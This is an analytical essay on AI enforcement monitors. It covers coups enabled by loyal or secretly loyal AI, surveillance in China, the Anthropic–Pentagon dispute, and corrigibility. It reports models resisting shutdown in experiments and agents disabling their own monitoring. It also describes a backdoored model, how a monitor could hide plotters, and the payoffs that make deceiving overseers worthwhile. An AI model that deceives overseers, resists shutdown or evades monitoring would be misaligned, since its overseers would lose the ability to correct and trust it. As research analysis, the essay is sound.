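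Adjusting thousands of penalties would also be difficult, because legislators rarely based them on a known chance of detection. Stigler found that the maximum fine for reducing freight rates could be ten times as high for a barge operator as for a trucker. Someone also has to estimate the harm each offence causes, and an enforcer that does this itself can exaggerate the harm to justify a severe penalty. Lower penalties therefore protect people only when someone else sets them.

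Incomplete enforcement also lets officials choose whom to punish. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, define the rule of law as predictable rules that bind citizens and the state alike, without selective enforcement. They add that most lawbreaking is self-interested, such as fraud, theft and bribery, rather than civil disobedience. According to Stanford CIS, the legal scholars Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng favour more enforcement by design because it discriminates less or works better. Dudgeon's case supports them to some extent, since a law the authorities rarely used still gave the police a reason to read his diaries.

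This is a good argument against keeping unused laws, but a legislature can repeal them. Full enforcement would have treated gay men in Northern Ireland consistently by punishing all of them. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. An enforcer that writes the rules can also discriminate without enforcing them selectively, by exempting its allies and applying the rules consistently to everyone else. One programmer in the speeding experiment wanted to write an exemption for herself.

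Full enforcement might get rid of bad laws sooner. In his 1869 inaugural address, the American president Ulysses S. Grant said he knew of no better way to get bad laws repealed than "their stringent execution". Lax enforcement can protect a law. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state almost never enforced it. Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton opened a birth control clinic in New Haven later that year, and police arrested them within days. They appealed, and the court struck down the ban in 1965.

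Prosecutions also helped change the law in England. In 1954 a court sent the journalist Peter Wildeblood to prison for homosexual offences. The publicity around his trial helped prompt the government to set up the Wolfenden committee. The committee heard evidence from him and in 1957 recommended the reform that Parliament passed ten years later.

Whether strict enforcement provokes repeal probably depends on who suffers from it. If every speeding driver in Britain received a ban, the law would change quickly, because drivers are a large share of the electorate. Northern Ireland in the 1970s had roughly 450,000 men over 21. If 2% of them had sex with men, full enforcement would have meant imprisoning up to 9,000 people, about three times as many as its prisons then held. That might have shocked the public into reform, but 9,000 men could not have outvoted Paisley's supporters, and many of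 the 9,000 would have been in prison during the debate. Even a large majority would need a legislature that could overrule the enforcer. Public anger might change nothing if the monitor drafted the laws and decided which protests to permit.

A monitor could instead enforce only norms that almost everyone accepts, which is how Bostrom limits his argument. Zittrain agrees that murder would be a good candidate for prevention by design, if that were possible. Societies don't need people to commit murder to find out whether banning it is a good idea. The argument from legal change has almost no force against preventing acts of mass destruction.

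The difficulty is keeping the list short. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. That July, police in Virginia arrested Richard and Mildred Loving in their bedroom for having married. Their case led the Supreme Court to strike down all laws against interracial marriage in 1967. A monitor required to stop anything that 90% of people disapproved of could have prevented their marriage. Bostrom's threshold of more than 99% is stricter, and people can disapprove of a marriage without wanting it prevented by force. But if the enforcer measures public opinion, words the poll questions and decides which acts count as mass destruction, even a 99% threshold does little to restrain it.

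## Who commands the enforcer

Whoever commands a monitor decides which acts it looks for and whom it leaves alone. Until now, rulers who wanted this kind of control needed large numbers of soldiers, police and clerks, and some of those people refused to help. An automated enforcer could do the same work without them. This danger exists even if AI stays under human control, because a perfectly obedient enforcer would also obey a tyrant.

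### People who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag legislators out of the building, which he denies. The troops moved slowly and crowds got in their way. Within three hours, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

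A ruler who expects officials to refuse an order may never give it, so the possibility of refusal restrains rulers even when nobody refuses. Officials can also delay or resign.

But people often obey terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men told them to shoot Jewish residents of the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse anyone who felt unable to. Only about a dozen accepted at once, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that no more than a fifth of the men assigned to shoot avoided it. Human reluctance is a weak check, although a few hours of it made a difference in Seoul.

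The size of the Stasi gives an idea of how many people automation could replace. By 1989 it employed about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 East Germans, in addition to its informers. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon might need about 5 million officers worldwide, or about 10,000 for a country of East Germany's size. A government could vet 10,000 people for loyalty much more carefully than 91,000. The monitor would also watch the officers, so it might detect that one was planning to talk to a journalist.

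### Three ways to capture a monitor

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this loss of human checks in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI more capable than top human experts could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

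Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders unquestioningly by default, because there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law. But a head of state often commands the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to want AI that follows orders. In one scenario, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. It is also hard to specify what such a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

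An order to a monitor could be much less dramatic. Suppose a president asks for the movements and private messages of everyone who met an opposition leader last month. Human analysts might ask for a warrant, stall or alert the press. A monitor trained to obey would produce the information in seconds. One trained to obey only lawful orders might do the same if the government's lawyers had approved the search.

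**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In April 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought anyone who tried to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system would struggle to hide it. It expects hiding one to become easier once AI does most AI research. A company's chief executive could then have AI systems build a secretly loyal model, which would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the company sells to governments.

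A secretly loyal monitor could help its master by not reporting some plots. Suppose a monitor misses 80 of 8,000 plotters by accident and deliberately ignores 20 more. Its detection rate would fall from 99% to 98.75%, and nobody would notice because nobody knows the true number of plotters. Testers could check it with invented plotters, but it would still report them unless the testers happened to guess whose plots it was protecting.

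**Exclusive access.** Rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had equally capable AI, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, AI that speeds up research could extend the leader's advantage, and governments might merge projects for security. Within each project, employees could lose access to the strongest models while executives or senior officials kept it.

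Several proposed monitors, including Goertzel's AI Nanny and Turchin's AI police, would create exclusive access by design. Whoever commanded such a system could read the plans of opponents, judges and legislators, none of whom could build anything comparable in response.

These factors reinforce one another, since someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to insert loyalties that auditors with weaker tools could not find. All three depend on AI far more capable than that of early 2025, and the first two also require governments to use it widely in important institutions. Soldiers and police officers are still overwhelmingly human. Forethought believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if people start preparing them early enough.

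### Evidence from China

It is hard to measure whether AI helps a regime survive. Governments buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to avoid this problem.

One study compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records from nearly 3 million government procurement contracts. After unrest, local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras. Most of the increase in AI purchases came in the following quarter, which suggests the agencies were responding to the unrest.

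Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the purchases worked by comparing how weather affected protests in different areas. Weather changes how likely people are to protest, but it is not affected by what the police buy. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already accumulated more AI. The technology may therefore have prevented some protests. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect, so the difference is unlikely to be due to these areas being richer or more modern.

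Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and more of the jobs were skilled desk work. The argument about refusal predicts this change, although China's police are far from fully automated.

The purchases also helped the companies that made the technology. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In effect, government spending on repression helped to fund better AI, some of which the government could use for more repression.

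The incidents came from a database of news reports, so the effect could be overstated if the same areas were also better at suppressing news. Beraja and colleagues conclude only that AI provides part of the state's power to coerce, not that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Other governments are buying the same technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. Their institutions tended to deteriorate around the same time. The imports may not have caused the decline, since a government already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy surveillance equipment.

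There is also evidence that language models are used in Chinese censorship. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about police extorting money from business owners, and a passage using the idiom "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which describes how followers desert someone who loses power. A keyword filter would probably miss the idiom's political meaning. The dataset referred to "public opinion work", a term for censorship and propaganda, but did not show who had built it.

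In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts whose users got help from ChatGPT with code for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users claimed that they sent the results to the Chinese authorities. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, described in *The Party's AI* how China's online censors, police, courts and prisons use AI. These sources show that people are automating the work of censors and analysts, but unlike the facial-recognition study, they do not measure the effect on unrest.

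### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic has tested whether an AI supplier can refuse to help with surveillance. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

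Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either. He also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore still permit much surveillance, including the use of phone location data that agencies buy without a warrant.

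On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

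Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the military and some other agencies. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formalised the supply chain designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

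### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had used two laws. The laws define the risk differently, which helps explain why the courts disagreed.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Nature of the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Includes manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
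| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She noted in her order, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. She also wrote that under Hegseth's announcement, a business that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not be a defence contractor.

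In August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute. She rejected a separate claim based on the separation of powers. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but not that it could impose these penalties.

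The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

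In September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover subversive and deceptive acts, and that openly enforcing a restriction was neither.

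Both rulings therefore stood, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's was still in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had still not decided whether to rehear it on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

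### Should a company limit an elected government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so their contract terms can restrict a government much as legislation would. A company that now forbids surveillance could later forbid something most voters want. Lazar gives the example of the company behind COMPAS, which has similar power over bail decisions.

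The government also had practical concerns. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny identifies the operation from the court record as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

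Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had offered to help it move to another supplier. Its restrictions were only contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the D.C. Circuit's majority pointed out that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever.

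The democratic argument is a good reason for the government to change suppliers if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but a poor reason to stop unrelated contractors from using Claude, because the government can carry out its policies without punishing a company that declines to help. Congress could settle the surveillance question more legitimately than either side by passing a law that binds every agency and supplier, though so far it has not even banned agencies from buying location data.

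Anthropic's refusal was also easier to get around than refusals by thousands of soldiers or analysts would have been. One company made the decision for every copy of Claude, so the department only had to replace one supplier. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work elsewhere by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The refusal drew publicity and delayed the department, but could not stop another company from accepting the terms.

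The effect on other suppliers may therefore matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. If companies become afraid to refuse, governments will face less resistance as they replace staff with AI.

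### Watching the officials

Defenders of AI enforcement can reply that a monitor would also restrain the people in charge. Software could check every search of a police database against open cases, and would quickly flag an officer looking up his former wife. People planning a coup have to communicate, and a monitor could detect their communications too.

This would probably work well against junior officials, but less well against whoever receives the monitor's reports. If the reports go only to the president, the president learns which officials are disloyal, but nobody learns what the president is doing. The recipient must also be willing to act on warnings, which Australia's government was not with Robodebt.

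The reports could also go to courts, opposition parties and the press. But senior officials would have a plausible excuse for exempting themselves, since recordings of a defence secretary's meetings would be valuable to foreign spies. If the courts and the opposition could compel access anyway, they would share control of the monitor, and the system would no longer be fully centralised.

### The dangers of dispersed power

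Leaving power dispersed can also protect abusers. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower had to send federal troops to get them in. Wider access to advanced AI would add to the danger of mass destruction that Bostrom describes. Forethought acknowledges the trade-off and advises governments to avoid centralising AI development "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks".

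The relative size of the two risks therefore matters. If a monitor removed 4 percentage points of catastrophic risk over a century, a 4% chance that someone would use it to seize power permanently during that time would cancel the benefit. Spread evenly over the century, a 4% chance is about 1 in 2,450 each year.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. That averages to roughly a 2% chance of a successful coup per country each year, about 50 times the limit in the example. This comparison overstates the risk for a monitor run by a stable democracy, because such countries rarely have coups. Most coup leaders also lost power eventually, so few of these coups would count as permanent. But Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal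 to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A government with an automated enforcer would need far fewer of those soldiers.

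## Whether humans could keep control of the enforcer

A tyrant can misuse only a monitor that obeys orders. A monitor powerful enough for its task might not have to obey anyone, including the government that built it. Whether it obeyed would then depend on its goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the goals of a system more capable than its overseers.

### The control dilemma

The problem comes from the task itself:

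1. To prevent catastrophes reliably, a monitor must be able to defeat any group that tries to evade it, including well-funded laboratories and governments.
2. One way to evade a monitor is to disable it, so it must also protect its software, sensors and power supply.
3. Its overseers are a group of people too, with roughly the same intelligence as the people it has to defeat.
4. A monitor fit for its task could therefore defeat its overseers if they tried to correct it or switch it off.
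5. Only its goals would then stop it from doing so.

Turchin and colleagues argue that the first advanced AI would need military infrastructure to stop rival AIs, and that this infrastructure would also help it prevent humans from switching it off. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that an AI system, unlike other machines, can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

The third step is the weakest. Unlike other groups, overseers can test the monitor before release, inspect its code and keep control of its power supply. But a criminal could gain use of these controls by stealing the overseers' passwords or threatening their families, so the monitor would have a reason to guard against the use of those controls. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that legislatures can delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can judge the results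 and take the power back. An agent far more capable than its overseers, however, would understand them much better than they understood it.

### Small errors, enforced everywhere

Overseers would probably need to correct the enforcer at some point, because even careful builders can get part of a norm wrong. Suppose the builders tell it to stop anyone from giving another person a potentially lethal dose of a drug, but forget to exempt palliative care. It would then wrongly deny treatment to *N* × *w* × *d* people, where *N* is the population, *w* is the share who need such a dose and *d* is the share of those cases that the enforcer detects.

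If one person in 1,000 needs such a dose each year, *N* × *w* is 8 million. A monitor that misread the law and detected every case would deprive all 8 million people of treatment. Police who made the same mistake but detected only 1% of cases would deprive 80,000, and the first doctors they arrested could challenge the police in court.

In these cases the monitor has correctly identified what its norm forbids, so they are not false positives. Better detection reduces false positives but makes a badly written norm more harmful.

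A system that searches for the most effective way to achieve a goal can find methods its designers never considered. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warn in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to make those preferences easier to satisfy. A monitor told to minimise violence might confine everyone to their homes. Its designers could forbid that, but they would also have to anticipate every other shortcut.

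### Corrigibility

Such errors would do less damage if the monitor let people fix them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It would have to:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
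- preserve the programmers' control as it changes or builds other systems.

One argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist correction. A monitor whose goal is to enforce a norm against drug use expects to enforce it less if its overseers change that goal. Even if the monitor understands that they meant to exempt palliative care, it is still pursuing the goal they actually gave it.

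Soares and colleagues object to penalising deception as a remedy, because it would encourage the system to look for ways of influencing people that fell outside the programmers' definition of deception. They want a system with no motive to resist, since one with such a motive may eventually find a way to do so.

Designers could instead reward the system for shutting down, but the reward is difficult to set. Suppose a monitor scores 100 points if it keeps running and *c* points if its overseers press a shutdown button. There is a 50% chance that they will press it. The monitor could deceive them and reduce the chance to 10%, but it would then score only 95 points for running. Its expected scores are:

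- without deception: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *c*
- with deception: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × *c*

Deception benefits the monitor if *c* is below 88.75. If *c* is too high, the monitor has a motive to make shutdown more likely. If it could raise the chance of shutdown to 90% for the same loss, perhaps by doing something alarming, it would benefit from doing so if *c* were above 101.25.

The safe range is therefore 88.75 to 101.25. If manipulation lowered the monitor's score by only 0.1 points, the range would shrink to about 99.8 to 100.03. A more capable monitor would probably find ways to manipulate people that lose fewer points, so its designers would have to match the two scores almost exactly.

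A technique called utility indifference aims to give the monitor the same expected score whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. The monitor would then have no reason to interfere with the button, but it would also have no reason to repair it. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats stable indifference to correction as an unsolved problem.

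Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its goals. In the "off-switch game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that an AI will accept shutdown if it is trying to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are, because the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it may be making a mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this result assumes the AI is already trying to satisfy human preferences, and that getting an AI to do so is a difficult open problem. It proposes a method intended to work with any goal.

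Uncertainty also helps only if the system is uncertain about what its goal should be. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine designed to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but certain that satisfaction is what matters. It would then resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

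A monitor that let almost anyone switch it off, as a chatbot safely could, would be useless against terrorists. It has to obey its legitimate overseers and resist everyone else, so it must decide who those overseers are. After a disputed election or a coup, people might be fighting over that question.

### Would a capable monitor resist?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the usual arguments do not show that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Staying switched on helps with most goals, but an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. He compares this with his dog, which would like to eat revolting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and a disaster would frustrate many of the AI's goals.

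A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) suggests that AI systems are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have made it perform well in training. Thorstad replies that current models generalise better than this assumption implies. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes. A model that has learned to accept shutdown may likewise accept it in unfamiliar situations.

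The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic still. He argues that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, so that a roughly corrigible system would tend to correct its own remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* conjectures instead that AI systems will tend to have settled goals, but acknowledges that no result shows which view is right.

These arguments are less reassuring about a monitor than about other AI. A monitor's task gives it a reason to suspect people who try to disable it, so it might interpret a shutdown request as part of a plot. Thorstad also considers only whether an AI would stop when its actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. A monitor might stop in that case but still refuse a smaller correction, such as an exemption for palliative care, because it thought its overseers were wrong.

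Experiments on whether models accept shutdown have given mixed results. In a 2026 study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Explaining the reason for the shutdown also worked.

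In 2026 OpenAI also reported that its AI agents had disabled their own monitoring during real work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It said that it had no "satisfying explanation". The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

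These reports show that an agent can weaken human oversight while doing an ordinary job, and that its developers may not know why. They leave open whether the agents wanted to escape control and how often such behaviour occurs. People discovered these cases and could respond to them, but they might not be able to do so with a far more capable system. Even if the agents were only following their instructions too zealously, the same tendency would be worrying in a monitor, because it might treat its overseers as an obstacle.

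### Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection

The AI Nanny is meant to give researchers time to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. According to Turchin and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon object that making the Nanny safe would first require solving almost all the same problems. Its designers would have to express its goals correctly and ensure that it kept them for up to 200 years. The Nanny would also have to predict which actions most people would oppose. Researchers who could do all this might already be close to building a safe superintelligence.

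The less a safe Nanny's research overlaps with the research needed for a safe superintelligence, the longer the Nanny would be useful. Suppose that a safe superintelligence requires 30 years of research. If a safe Nanny requires 90% of that work, it would be ready after 27 years and could protect the world for only three. Work specific to the Nanny could also delay the superintelligence. If the Nanny requires only 30% of the work, it would be ready after nine years and could protect the world for the other 21.

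Goertzel expects the Nanny to be much easier to build, partly because it would not redesign itself radically, so its builders would not have to preserve its goals through such changes. They would still have to choose the right goals and make the Nanny accept correction.

He also says that the difficulty depends on the type of AI. He expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that programmers could specify, which would make it fairly easy to turn into a Nanny. He thought this might be much harder if the AI closely imitated the brain and its designers understood little about how it represented the world. Today's leading models resemble his harder case because, although they don't imitate the brain closely, they learn most of their behaviour in training and their developers understand them only partly.

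Sotala and Yampolskiy raise a similar objection to plans for integrating many advanced AIs into human society. They argue that humans and narrow AI could not stop the dangerous ones indefinitely, so the enforcers would have to be advanced AIs that reliably shared human values. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on creating safe AI in the first place.

### Possible safeguards

Narrow systems avoid much of the dilemma. Soares and colleagues note that programmers can easily make a simple system shut down, and that the problem begins when a system is intelligent enough to consider disabling its shutdown code. But a monitor that cannot reason about its own off switch may fail to understand what a clever opponent is planning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or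 connect them to important decisions. Robodebt, for instance, had no intelligence but kept producing unlawful debts for years.

Goertzel proposes giving the Nanny an inhibition against changes to its goals. If this inhibition covered changes made by people, the Nanny would have a reason to resist correction. If it covered only the Nanny's changes to itself, the Nanny could use its robot factories to build another system without the same restrictions. Its designers would also need to make it corrigible.

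A fixed term limits how long a mistake can last if the monitor respects the term. Two hundred years is far too long for this purpose. A monitor whose power expired every month unless its overseers renewed it would be safer, because they could stop the monitor by doing nothing. However, the monitor would have a reason to influence each renewal or find another source of power.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI only one final goal, to be shut down. Such an AI would have no reason to keep power, and if it became able to shut itself down without permission, it would do so, which would warn its developers. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. Their proposal suits experimental AI better than a monitor, which is supposed to keep working.

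Human officers are a stronger safeguard when the monitor needs them to make arrests, because they can refuse. But if the monitor chooses which recordings they see, they cannot object to what it hides. Random checks help only if the monitor hides recordings often. If it hid one recording in a million, officers who checked 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a hidden one.

Speed makes human review harder too. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that people have fewer chances to intervene in time as machines become more autonomous, and cite the 2010 "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed. Adding courts and auditors may not solve the problem. Rost argues that separate checks start to fail together when a system is far more capable than people, because every check depends on someone being able to oversee the system.

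Several monitors could check one another. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of AIs that could stop a rogue member because their combined intelligence would be much greater than that of any single member. Suppose three monitors watch a fourth, and each has a 1% chance of missing its misconduct. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a million cases. But if a shared flaw makes them fail together in 0.1% of cases, the chance that all three miss it is about one in 1,000.

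Monitors trained by different organisations, on different data, would probably share fewer flaws. They might still cooperate against their overseers, or fight one another. Turchin and colleagues warn that humanity could perish or become a hostage in a war between AIs. If the monitors merely disagreed, their overseers would know where to look for problems, which they might never learn from a single monitor.

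## Whether an AI enforcer could have legitimate authority

Suppose engineers overcame these problems and built a monitor that worked well and cared only about people's good. Nobody could overrule it, but it would never abuse its power. It would still watch billions of people and stop some of them from doing what they had chosen. Anyone it stopped could reasonably ask what gave it the right to do so.

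That right has two parts. Authority is the ability to give people a duty to obey, as a teacher does by setting homework. A permission to coerce allows someone to restrict what others do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that AI can coerce people without commanding them. A self-driving car, for example, can stay below a certain speed without ordering its passenger to slow down. A monitor that blocked forbidden acts would mostly need the permission to coerce.

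Public support would not settle whether an AI enforcer had legitimate authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of the public's belief that those in power hold it rightfully, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. That belief matters in practice because people cooperate more readily with authorities they accept. But the public can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, note that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became known. They add that people question an institution less once it is part of daily life, so support for a monitor might grow whether or not it had a right to rule.

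### Good results without a right to rule

Stone and Mittelstadt observe that a careful investor isn't entitled to take over a reckless friend's finances, even if the investor would manage them far better.

According to Lazar, any exercise of power can restrict people's freedom, place some people above others, and prevent a community from shaping its own rules. Good results may outweigh these objections, but they do not remove them. Removing them also requires proper procedure and proper authority. Proper procedure includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons and accepting review. Proper authority means that the right people hold the power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would balance privacy against public health. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health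 authorities of democratic countries.

In an emergency, an AI would not need a mandate to stop someone from releasing a deadly pathogen, just as a bystander does not need one to grab a gunman's arm. Stone and Mittelstadt similarly allow that apartheid South Africa's government could justifiably enforce its law against murder even though it had no right to rule.

The comparison with a bystander who grabs an attacker is probably the best defence of a monitor that prevents only mass murder. However, it justifies only intervening at the moment of the attack, and the monitor finds attackers by watching everyone else as well. The bystander has not spent years recording the whole street, and a court can decide afterwards whether he grabbed the right person.

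### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a theory that suits the monitor better, because it judges authorities mainly by what they do for the people under them. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions in his answer:

- People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority's instructions than if they rely on their own judgement.
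- On the matter in question, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its instructions on its own assessment of those same reasons.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) applies the theory to a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from its marina. The board knows more than the members about running a marina, and most members don't mind leaving the decision to it, so they have a duty to follow the rule. If making that decision were an important part of a member's autonomy, the board might lack authority over her. By the same reasoning, a monitor could have authority over how people store explosives but not over whom they marry, even if it could choose better spouses for them.

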